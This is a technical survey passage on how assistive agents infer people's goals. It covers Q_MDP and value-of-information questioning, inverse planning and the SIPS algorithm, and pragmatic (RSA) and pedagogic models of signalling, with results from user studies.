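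A theorem in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) implies that Q_MDP never underestimates what an assistant can achieve. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives a very small example in which an agent must guess a hidden state. The best achievable value is 0.5, but Q_MDP gives a higher value to waiting, as if waiting would reveal the state. In other problems, the same overestimation makes an assistant act too early. For instance, an assistant that can turn back halfway may set off for the red key at once because it expects to find out a step later whether that was a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who use Q_MDP in their assistant, also found that the assistant acts confidently when the goal is very uncertain.

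Q_MDP is a reasonable choice when the robot keeps receiving evidence about the goal without having to seek it. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used it for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot helps. The person provides input all the time, so the robot has little need to ask questions or otherwise seek information, and Javdani et al. expected frequent questions to frustrate people. Because Q_MDP averages over goals, the robot can also help before it knows what the person wants. If moving forward brings the hand closer to two objects, the robot moves forward even when each is equally likely to be the goal.

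This kind of one-step reasoning is exact in the games of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, where one well-chosen action identifies the goal. But they show that an action chosen only to get the task done may not identify it. In their example, a human and a robot each add one block to a half-built structure. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Everyone building A will place their block at the side, but so will half of those building B. If the robot's initial belief in A is 0.2, seeing a block at the side raises it only to 1/3. The robot then puts its own block on top, which ruins shape A, and no move by the human could have prevented this. The same thing happens whenever the initial belief in A is below 1/3, however rational the robot assumes the human to be. The problem disappears if people who want B always start with the top, which takes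 no extra effort, and the robot expects them to.

### Planning over beliefs

An assistant that plans over beliefs considers how each action might change what it knows. Fern and colleagues do this by sampling. For each action, their program draws a goal from the current belief, simulates what the person would do next and updates the belief. It repeats this to a chosen depth, then uses a short-sighted rule. In the four-gem example, a depth of one is enough to find that asking is worth 8.8. With enough samples and depth, the result comes as close to optimal as desired, but the computation grows exponentially with depth. Five actions with two samples each produce 10 branches at depth one and 1,000 at depth three.

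Looking ahead only for questions takes less computation. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the net value of a question as the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now, minus a penalty for asking. For "Which gem do you want?" this is 10 − 3 − 1.2 = 5.8. "Is it the red one?" has the same penalty but a net value of 2.3, because the assistant would still have to guess after a "no".

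Some systems instead decide whether to ask a question based on how uncertain they are. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when the entropy of its belief outweighs a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. Entropy is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure whether the answer would change how the assistant should help. If one key opened both the blue and the green door, asking which door the person wanted would reduce the entropy without changing what the assistant should fetch.

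Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared these approaches in assistants based on language models. Their assistant asks a question only if asking has a higher expected value than acting immediately. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer with little effort, the assistant often calculated that it was better to answer first and be corrected. An action then yields information much as a question does, so Q_MDP's neglect of questions does little harm.

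### Experiments with people

Fern and colleagues tested short-sighted rules on 12 computer science graduate students in two games. In the doorman game, the student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch an item such as wood or gold, and the assistant opened doors. In the kitchen game, the student prepared one of eight recipes, and the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. The assistants began with a Boltzmann model of the user.

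One version used Q_MDP values, and the other used "rollouts", which estimate an action's value by simulating the user finishing the task alone afterwards.

| Game and rule | Actions needed without help | Actions users took with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman, Q_MDP | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doorman, rollouts | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen, Q_MDP | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen, rollouts | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

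The savings are probably underestimates, because they are measured against a perfect user acting without help. In the doorman game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

The larger difference in the kitchen fits what we know about Q_MDP. Fern and colleagues observed that the Q_MDP version waited until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, while the rollout version acted sooner. In a rollout, the assistant gives no further help, so waiting appears useless, whereas Q_MDP overestimates the value of waiting. This hardly matters in the doorman game, because opening a wrong door is no worse than doing nothing.

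The tests of deeper planning used only simulated users. In the doorman game, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game, it brought no significant improvement. This is some evidence that a helper can learn the goal in ordinary tasks without much planning, though both games had short lists of goals and the students had been told what to aim for.

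A third experiment used records of 810 real requests to open or save a file, in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders at a time and revised its suggestions after each click. Simulated users needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for an existing program built for this task and 2.6 for the Windows default. Real users may overlook a good suggestion, but the simulated users accepted every suggestion that shortened the path and otherwise navigated perfectly, which is very close to what the theory assumes.

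### When help can do harm

The entropy bound still holds for some kinds of harm. If each rejected offer also annoys the person as much as losing five accepted ones, there are still at most three rejections for eight equally likely goals, and the bound on total loss rises from 3 to 18. But the coarsened-posterior rule would no longer be sensible, because it makes an offer at every step, even when staying silent would be better.

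Much more depends on the assumption that a rejected offer leaves the world unchanged. An assistant that fetches the wrong key on its only trip can't use what it learns afterwards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that when an agent must make an irreversible decision early, it often can't meaningfully limit its worst-case regret, even if the human can tell it the true reward function later.

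The person must also be able to refuse the assistant's proposals, and Fern and Tadepalli argue that giving the user the final say is reasonable in many applications. Refusing is harder when the person and the assistant act on the same object at once. In Javdani and colleagues' user study of the shared robot arm, people finished faster and with less input under the Q_MDP method than under a simpler one that helped only with the most likely goal. They still tended to prefer the simpler method, and some explained that with Q_MDP they had given up control for speed.

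Similarly, the kitchen game falls outside the class of helper-action MDPs because the cook could not ignore what the assistant did. Fern and colleagues kept the possible damage small by forbidding the assistant to pour ingredients into the bowl, the one step that nobody could undo.

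## How can a goal be inferred from actions?

The four-gem example used made-up probabilities for a step left. A program could learn such probabilities from records for folders that a user opens every day, but it would have no records for a new goal or an unfamiliar building. Inverse planning instead computes the probabilities from the general assumption that people tend to pursue their goals efficiently. An observer who can plan a route to a goal can then predict roughly what someone with that goal would do.

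The observer still starts with a prior over goals and updates it by Bayes' rule. The new parts are a planner, which computes the value of each action for someone with goal g, and a choice rule, which turns these values into action probabilities.

### From path lengths to probabilities

In a maze, we can set the value Q_g(s, a) of an action to minus the number of steps in the shortest route to g that begins with that action. The usual choice rule is Boltzmann rationality:

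P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s, and a higher β favours the best ones more strongly.

In the four-gem example, suppose the person can step left, straight ahead or right, and only has to reach the correct door. The table gives the length of the shortest route after each first step, and the resulting probability that the person steps left when β = 1.

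| Goal | Left | Straight | Right | Probability of a step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Yellow | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0.47 |
| Blue | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0.11 |
| Green | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.11 |

For red, the probability is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁸) = 0.79. Only the differences between routes matter, so blue and green get the same probability even though the green door is farther away. The results are fairly close to the made-up 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 in the original example.

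The belief after one step left depends on β:

| β | Red | Yellow | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When β is zero, people act at random and the assistant learns nothing from the step. As β grows, the probabilities of blue and green fall almost to zero, but the probability of red never rises above two thirds, because someone who wants the yellow gem also goes left half the time. With a high β, the assistant learns quickly from efficient people but is badly misled when they make a mistake. At β = 3, if someone who wants the blue gem steps left by mistake, the assistant's belief in blue falls from 0.25 to 0.002.

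The prior can depend on distance too. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, assumes that people are more likely to want things near them.

### Comparison with human judgments

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on volunteers at MIT. The volunteers watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. In the first experiment, 16 people watched until the film paused, then rated how likely each of three marked places was to be the alien's goal. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely each place was to have been the goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

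Baker and colleagues compared four models that make different assumptions about goals. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings, on data not used to fit the model.

| Assumption about the goal | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed place | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It may change after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One fixed place, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
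| Only the latest step is evidence | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a simple heuristic, and in the first experiment it did almost as well as the best one. Most of the aliens walked fairly directly to their goals, so the latest step was usually enough to infer the goal. In some films, however, the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, although going through the gap would have been the shortest way to place B. Its next steps fitted A and B equally well, yet people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic gave them about equal probability. To infer that A is more likely, an observer has to consider what the alien would have done if it had wanted B, which requires planning.

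No single model matched people's ratings best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people also infer what kind of goal an agent has, since in each experiment the assumption that best explained the aliens' paths also matched people's ratings best. The best value of β also varied, from 0.5 in the second experiment to 5 in the third. An assistant therefore can't simply take its settings from these results, which come from small groups of people and very simple mazes.

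A person may also act on a false belief. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker (2012) described a student looking for lunch who can see a Korean food truck but not the parking spot behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck, finds a Lebanese one behind the building, and goes back to the Korean one. People tend to conclude that the student was hoping for a Mexican truck, which isn't there.

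Baker's model infers beliefs and desires together by treating the student as someone who plans with incomplete information. Its correlation with the ratings of 16 people was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student already knew where the trucks were, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.11. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presented a model that also infers what the person perceives.

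Baker describes the analysis as assuming "hypothetically unbounded computational resources", so a close match with people's answers doesn't show that people reach them by the same computation.

### A planning problem for every goal

Each possible goal gives the observer a separate MDP to solve. Baker solved them by value iteration, which updates the value of every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. This is easy in a maze of 153 squares, but a maze with keys and doors can have around 100,000 states, because the state includes which keys the person holds and which doors are open. Adding beliefs also makes the computation much larger. The food-truck model used seven levels of desire for each of three trucks, giving 343 combinations, and each combination required approximately solving a POMDP.

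NIPE avoids solving the whole maze by using A\* search. This method looks for a route from the current state and first explores the states for which the distance so far plus an estimate of the remaining distance is smallest. But it still has to find optimal plans for every goal, and finding them can itself be intractable. (The complexity of inverse planning as a whole is a separate question.)

This requirement is odd because the observer has to plan perfectly for every goal a person crossing a maze might have, while that person plans imperfectly for only one.

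### Watching someone who plans as they go

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, therefore changed the model of the person. In their model, people think a little, act, and think again:

1. The person draws a random search budget, which is the number of states they will consider. In the main experiments it averaged 38.
2. They search from where they are, using a noisy version of A\*.
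3. When the budget runs out, they adopt the plan that leads to the last state they selected, even if it stops short of the goal.
4. They follow this plan without further thought until it ends or something unexpected happens, and then plan again.

The search selects a state s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/τ), where f(s) is the distance so far plus the estimated distance to the goal, and τ sets the amount of noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly set τ to 0.1, which makes a state with an f(s) one step higher about 22,000 times less likely to be selected. So the simulated person's mistakes come mainly from stopping the search early and from bad estimates of distance, which in the mazes usually ignored walls and doors.

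Their inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a particle filter. Each particle is a guess that consists of a goal and a plan, with a weight that reflects how well it has predicted the person's behaviour. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create a number of particles for each goal, such as ten, with empty plans.
2. At each new step, check whether each particle's plan already covers it. If not, run one short search to extend the plan.
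3. Compare the state that each particle predicts with the observed one, and reduce the particle's weight if they differ. A prediction that is wrong by one square costs a factor of about 3,000.
4. Add up the weights for each goal and divide by the total. This is the current belief.
5. When a few particles hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weak ones.

The second step accounts for most of the reduction in computation. Suppose there are three goals with ten particles each, and a typical plan covers ten steps. After the initial planning, only about three particles need a new search at each step, and each search considers about 38 states. Together, the searches consider a little over 100 states per step in a maze with 100,000.

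An optional further step called rejuvenation proposes changes to the particles. It may bring back a discarded goal that now looks close, or plan again from the point where a particle's predictions went wrong.

### Accuracy and run time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which solves the MDP for each goal by value iteration and then applies the Boltzmann rule, much as Baker and colleagues did. Accuracy is how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the person's actions.

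| Puzzle | Goals | States | Accuracy, SIPS | Accuracy, Bayesian IRL | Seconds per action, SIPS | Seconds per action, Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Attacks on a computer network | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

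The taxi problem has only 125 states, so solving it completely takes little computation, and the older method was faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the gem and network puzzles, the older method did no better than chance, because value iteration was still far from finished after 250,000 updates. The two methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages, so their times are only roughly comparable, but SIPS also visited far fewer states, about 2,100 in the gem puzzle.

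Outperforming a method that fails to finish is fairly weak evidence for SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave the older method an unfair advantage by telling it in advance which states would come up. It was then more accurate than SIPS at the three-quarter point in all four puzzles, though SIPS did better early in the gem puzzle. A third method, plan recognition as planning, recomputes the best plan for every goal at each step. It was usually the most accurate, but it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS and took more than five minutes per action in the network puzzle. SIPS therefore gives up some accuracy for speed, which is often sensible for an assistant that has to keep up with a person.

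Many of the test cases came from simulated people who planned exactly as SIPS assumes. With action sequences from five real people, SIPS was 79% accurate in the gem puzzle and 73% accurate in the block puzzle, so it doesn't depend entirely on that match. It can still fail if its assumptions are wrong. In one test with blocks, its accuracy fell from 77% to 33% when the simulated people used a good estimate of the distance to their goal but SIPS assumed a much cruder one.

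### Mistakes and dead ends

People who plan only a short way ahead sometimes have to turn back. In one of the gem puzzles, a person takes a key, ignores a second one and opens a door, so the yellow gem seems to be their likely goal. Then they turn around to fetch the second key, which they need only for the blue gem. Human observers switch to blue soon after the turn, and so does SIPS. Turning back makes sense if the person wanted blue but hadn't thought about the second door, whereas someone heading for yellow would have no reason to do it.

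Under the Boltzmann rule, the observer changes its belief more slowly, because the rule treats every detour as a series of separate slips. In the four-gem example with β = 1, each step left multiplies the odds of red over blue by about 7.4, and each step right divides them by the same number. If someone walks four steps left and one step back, the odds are still about 400 to 1 in favour of red. They become even only when the person has returned to the starting point. (Baker and colleagues' changing-goal model can react faster, but it would explain the turn as a change of mind.)

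In another puzzle, the person makes a mistake that can't be undone. The blue gem is behind two doors, and each key works only once. The person walks past two keys they need, uses their only key on the first door and gets stuck. An efficient planner who wanted the blue gem would almost never do this, so Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers that the goal is the red gem. Plan recognition as planning goes back to equal probabilities, because no gem can be reached any longer. SIPS correctly infers the blue gem and continues to do so after the person is stuck, because a short search that ignores doors produces this bad plan. Such cases matter a lot for an assistant, because someone who is stuck needs help more than someone who is doing fine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even 18-month-old children offer help to adults whose plans have failed.

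In a small pilot study with ten action sequences, six of them inefficient or failed, SIPS's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the older method, despite its unfair advantage. The older method's settings may explain part of this gap. It discounted future rewards by 10% per step and used β = 5, so a person ten steps from a gem would be only about 1.4 times as likely to choose a direct step as one that makes the route two steps longer. Settings that penalized detours more might have matched people's judgments better on ordinary paths, but they would not have fixed the problem with dead ends.

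The results on failed plans also took more computation than the run times in the table suggest. Those experiments used 30 particles per goal instead of ten, and rejuvenation, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found hard to tune and left out of the speed tests.

Zhi Xuan writes in *Research Statement* that *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary et al., 2021) showed that SIPS can match human observers' inferences from failed plans in ways that standard algorithms can't. But people also make mistakes for reasons other than planning too little. Someone who misremembers where a key is may plan well and still go the wrong way, and the observer has to infer their beliefs too to understand why.

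### Later gains in speed

In later work on open-ended goals, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the random plans with estimated action values. At each step, a short search improves the previous estimates, and the Boltzmann rule turns them into probabilities. This combines the two models of the person, since the values come from limited planning and the person may also slip when acting. The observer can also calculate an action's probability directly instead of checking how many randomly generated plans include it.

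Zhi Xuan reports that SIPS can now process 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor. Each step of one gem puzzle takes about 13 milliseconds, compared with an average of 0.9 seconds in the 2020 experiments. At that speed, inferring a goal from a short list is no longer a serious obstacle in puzzles of this size.

Inferring a goal is harder for an assistant switched on halfway through a task, because it sees where the person is but not how they got there. It has to consider all the paths that could have led to the present state. An earlier method simulated complete journeys and discarded those that didn't pass through the observed state, which took more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal on a grid of 49 squares. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number to ten.

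Chandra and colleagues borrowed their method from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backwards from the camera to avoid computing light that never reaches it. Similarly, their algorithm starts at the observed state and extends a path back in time, giving more weight to earlier states from which a sensible person would have come. It extends another path forwards to the goal, so every simulated journey passes through the observed state. The algorithm also runs A\* backwards from the goal, so it can reuse most of the search when it needs the distance from another state.

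Its inferences correlated strongly with the judgments of 200 people. However, ten samples are not always enough. Error was measured on a scale from 0 (the same belief as with 1,000 samples) to 1 (no overlap with that belief). The average error was 0.03 to 0.05 in the simple grid but 0.36 in a block puzzle, where the older method's error was 0.99.

Chandra and colleagues' algorithm still considers every possible goal, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals. The 2020 version of SIPS has the same limitation, since it needs several particles for each goal. With ten per goal, the billion possible combinations of thirty gems would require ten billion particles.

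## How can a goal be inferred from what people say and show on purpose?

In the four-gem example, one step to the left cannot raise the assistant's belief that the person wants the red gem above two thirds, because someone who wants the yellow gem also goes left half the time. This limit assumes that the person walks as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants the yellow gem and knows the assistant is watching has a good reason to go straight ahead, since that route is just as short and makes red look unlikely. If the assistant expects this, a step left becomes much stronger evidence for red.

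An ordinary action that serves a person's goal may serve many other goals equally well. People choose a deliberate signal because it distinguishes their goal from the alternatives, so an assistant that expects such signals needs fewer observations to infer that goal. The best-known model of this reasoning describes how people use words.

### Literal and pragmatic listeners

The rational speech act (RSA) model comes from Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. Goodman and Frank's review *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016) presents it in three steps, where w is what the speaker has in mind, u is an utterance and P(w) is the listener's prior:

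1. A literal listener keeps every w for which the utterance is true: L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise.
2. A speaker prefers utterances that would lead this literal listener to the right w: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α log L₀(w | u)), which equals L₀(w | u) to the power of α. A higher α means a more consistent preference.
3. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker: L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) P(w).

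The third step is inverse planning again, applied to a choice of words instead of a route. The model includes a literal listener because otherwise the speaker would have to reason about a listener who reasons about the speaker, and so on without end.

Suppose the assistant can reach three keys, each for a different door: a large red key, a small red key and a small blue key. The person can call out only "red" or "large". With equal priors and α = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

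| Step | Word | Large red key | Small red key | Small blue key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | "red" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Literal listener | "large" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Speaker | "red" | 0.33 | 1 | – |
| Speaker | "large" | 0.67 | 0 | – |
| Pragmatic listener | "red" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener | "large" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A listener's probabilities sum to one across each row, and the speaker's sum to one down each column. Neither word is true of the blue key, so someone who wants it has to stay silent. On hearing "red", a literal assistant can only guess between the two red keys. A pragmatic assistant is 75% confident that the person wants the small one, because someone who wanted the large one would probably have said "large". With α = 4, its confidence rises to 94%.

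Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to bet on which of three shapes a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". A second group bet on which word a speaker would use. A third group guessed which object someone meant by an unfamiliar word, and these guesses provided the prior. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the full model than they look. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026) describes a critique by Sikos and others, who pointed out that only one in twelve of the situations required reasoning about an informative speaker. In the rest, either the word was unambiguous or the prior determined the answer. When Sikos and others repeated the experiment, a literal listener model with the same prior fitted the bets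 about as well as the full model.

### Showing and doing

The same idea works for actions. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compare it to teaching someone the concept of even numbers. The examples 2, 2 and 2 are all correct, but 2, 18 and 202 are much better, because the learner won't conclude that "even" means "two". In their model, someone who is demonstrating a task chooses a path with a probability that depends on what an observer would infer from it:

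P(path | goal, showing) ∝ P(goal | path)^α

This is the RSA speaker's rule with paths in place of words and an ordinary inverse planner in place of the literal listener. We can apply it to the first step in the four-gem example, using the route lengths from before and β = 1. After a step left, the assistant's belief in red depends on what it assumes about the person:

| Assumption about the person | Belief in red after one step left |
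|---|---|
| Only doing the task | 0.54 |
| Showing, α = 1 | 0.57 |
| Showing, α = 2 | 0.78 |
| Showing, α = 5 | 0.96 |

If the probabilities stayed the same at every step, an assistant that expects no signals would need to see six steps to the left to become as confident as in the last row. But the gain is very small when α is low. The gain depends on people choosing their signals carefully, and an assistant that expects careful signals from someone who is just walking will be overconfident.

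Ho and colleagues tested whether people demonstrate in this way in two experiments with 60 people each. In the first, people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal (the "doing" group), and half earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their path (the "showing" group). The model predicted that the showing group would prefer one of two equally short routes to each of two goals, because the other route initially looks like an approach to the third. On average, the showing group took the clearer route 1.82 times out of three and the doing group 1.05 times, although reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

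In the second experiment, each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, and people knew which were which. People who were doing the task took efficient routes to the exit. People who were demonstrating it made detours over the safe coloured tiles and sometimes walked back and forth between them. On average, they returned to previously visited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. Both groups won about the same number of points.

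Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. It still learned the true rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. So an assistant can get part of the benefit of deliberate demonstrations without a model of teaching.

### Teaching inside an assistance game

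The human in an assistance game isn't primarily a teacher. They want the gem, and informing the assistant is useful only if a better-informed assistant will help more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that acting as if alone can be suboptimal for this reason. Unlike their solution, the one that Fisac and colleagues propose allows for people who make mistakes and have agreed on nothing in advance. Their human follows a Boltzmann rule, and the assistant uses the same rule to interpret what the human does:

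P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ)

In ordinary inverse planning, the value Q depends on the state and the action. Here it also depends on b, the assistant's current belief, because the human considers how an action will change that belief and what the assistant will do as a result. Fisac and colleagues call such a human "pedagogic" and an assistant that expects this behaviour "pragmatic".

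The two equations are circular. The value of stepping left depends on what the assistant will conclude from it, which depends on how likely people with each goal are to step left, which depends on the value of stepping left. Fisac and colleagues resolve this by finding a fixed point, which is a set of action probabilities and interpretations that are consistent with each other. They do this for every step, working backwards from the end of the game. They assume that the human sees the assistant's action before choosing their own and can work out roughly what the assistant believes. They treat any errors in this estimate as noise in the human's choices.

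The result looks like a POMDP, except that the belief updates depend on the values the algorithm is computing. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make the problem tractable in general, because solving POMDPs is still PSPACE-complete. But their approach models the human more realistically and puts the problem in a form that approximate POMDP planners might be able to handle.

There may also be more than one fixed point. In their example, a person can press a blue or a red button to ask an assistant for a blue or a red object. If both expect the colours to match, neither has a reason to do anything else, but the same is true if both expect the colours to be swapped. There is even a fixed point where the person presses the buttons at random and the assistant ignores them. People tend to settle on matching colours, but the equations don't single out that convention.

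Fisac and colleagues tested their method on a small cooking game with 18 possible states of the food. They computed how often the human and robot would cook the correct recipe out of four, and compared this with the rate under standard inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human doesn't consider what the robot will infer.

| Human | Standard method | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
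| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

In a version with two recipes, the human wants soup, but the robot at first believes the human wants salad. The human signals the mistake by waiting one turn instead of chopping spinach, much as in the cooking game of Malik and colleagues. The pragmatic robot switches to soup, while a robot using the standard method learns too little from the signal and fails. The human does the same thing in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the robot's interpretation. This complements the finding of Ho and colleagues, where the improvement came from the demonstrator.

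The human in this test was simulated and followed the equations that the robot assumed, so the percentages show how much pedagogy and pragmatics can achieve when both players use them.

### How people help each other

In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) observed pairs of people playing something very close to an assistance game. One player, the principal, had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The players took turns and couldn't talk. On each turn, the helper could move a block or pass. Eighty pairs played ten games each, with goals from a set of 48.

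Principals mostly made moves that brought the goal closer, but such moves can differ a lot in how much they reveal about the goal. In one arrangement, moving a blue block to room C saves as much work as lifting a green block off a blue one, but the first move is consistent with six of the goals and the second with twelve. Kumar and Steyvers ranked the useful moves by how many goals each was consistent with, and found that principals' first moves were consistent with fewer goals than useful moves picked at random. Nobody had told the principals to teach or demonstrate anything. This is the best evidence among these studies that people signal their goals while trying to get something done, as Fisac and colleagues assume.

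Helpers passed on over 40% of their first turns and less often afterwards. Kumar and Steyvers compared two models of the helpers' behaviour. Both infer the goal by inverse planning and favour moves with a high expected value. The second also passes more often when the two most likely goals are close in probability, and it matched the helpers' first turns much better. Helpers may have been waiting for more evidence, as a good assistant sometimes should. Kumar and Steyvers point out that they may also have been unsure what kinds of goals were possible.

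The study provides less evidence on whether helpers are pragmatic. Both models of the helper assume a principal who simply makes useful moves, and Kumar and Steyvers did not test a helper who expects informative ones. They also fitted their models only to each player's first move. So the study provides reasonable evidence for pedagogic principals and cautious helpers, but hardly any for helpers who interpret a move by asking why the principal didn't make a clearer one.

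### What the extra reasoning costs

To interpret one utterance, the pragmatic listener has to consider everything the speaker might have meant, every utterance they could have used for each meaning, and how a literal listener would have interpreted each of those utterances. With 1,000 meanings and 1,000 utterances, this takes a billion steps. If the speaker and the listener each reason one level deeper, and the program recomputes each result every time it needs it, the number of steps grows by a factor of a million.

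A program can avoid most of this by storing the results. The literal listener, the speaker and the pragmatic listener are then three versions of one table with a million entries, and each further level takes one more pass through it. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) treats models of teaching, pragmatic language and robot cooperation as variants of one such procedure that differ in how many passes they make.

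Each additional pass also changes the listener's interpretation less. In the example with the keys, the probability that "red" means the small red key is 0.5 for the literal listener and 0.75 for the pragmatic one. One more round of speaker and listener raises it to 0.83, and another to 0.875.

The size of the table is harder to deal with. Goodman and Frank warn that the computation can become prohibitive as the number of possible meanings or utterances grows, and there is no practical limit to what a person might say. For actions, the alternatives are all the paths the person could have taken. Ho and colleagues had to limit their model to fairly short and probable paths, with at most four steps in the first experiment and between seven and eleven in the second. Some of their participants took more than 25 steps, and on a grid with four possible moves at each step, there are over 10¹⁵ sequences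 of that length.

An assistant can't simply leave out most of the alternatives, because the answer depends on which ones it considers. Suppose the person could also have said "small red". Then the small red key has a clear description, as the large one does. With α = 1, someone who wants either key would say "red" a third of the time, so the pragmatic listener is back to an even guess. If the longer phrase takes more effort and speakers are half as inclined to use it, "red" means the small key with probability 0.6. Goodman and Frank list how people come up with the relevant alternatives as an open question.

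Planning adds to the computation in an assistance game. A person who wants to influence the assistant's belief has to treat that belief as part of the state when planning, and the assistant has to solve this larger planning problem for every possible goal to interpret a single action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this nested reasoning altogether by assuming that the human makes one plan for both players and expects the assistant to follow it.

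### How many levels people use

If people reason only one or two levels deep, an assistant doesn't need to go deeper. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) uses two kinds of puzzle to distinguish three kinds of listener. In both puzzles, the speaker can use only certain words, and the listener has to pick one of three objects.

In the simple puzzle, the objects are a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle, the message is "red", and there is no word for "square". The answer is the red square, since the speaker could have said "triangle" for the other red object. As in the key example, a listener can solve this without assuming that the speaker tries to be informative, because even someone who picks true words at random would always say "red" for the square and only half the time for the triangle.

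In the complex puzzle, the objects are a red triangle, a red circle and a blue circle, and the message is again "red". Both red objects now have a second available word, so counting words doesn't distinguish them. The listener has to notice that "triangle" would have identified the triangle uniquely, while "circle" would have been ambiguous. This points to the red circle, but only if the speaker cares about being understood. The pragmatic listener in the RSA model reasons this way.

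Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, repeated the experiment with 254 people, five times as many as in the original analysis. People solved 72% of the simple puzzles and 62% of the complex ones, where guessing between the two matching objects would give 50%. The two studies sorted people as follows:

| Listener's assumption about the speaker | Franke and Degen | Mayn and Demberg |
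|---|---|---|
| None, takes the word literally | 30% | 34% |
| Speaker picks any true word | 56% | 26% |
| Speaker picks informative words | 14% | 40% |

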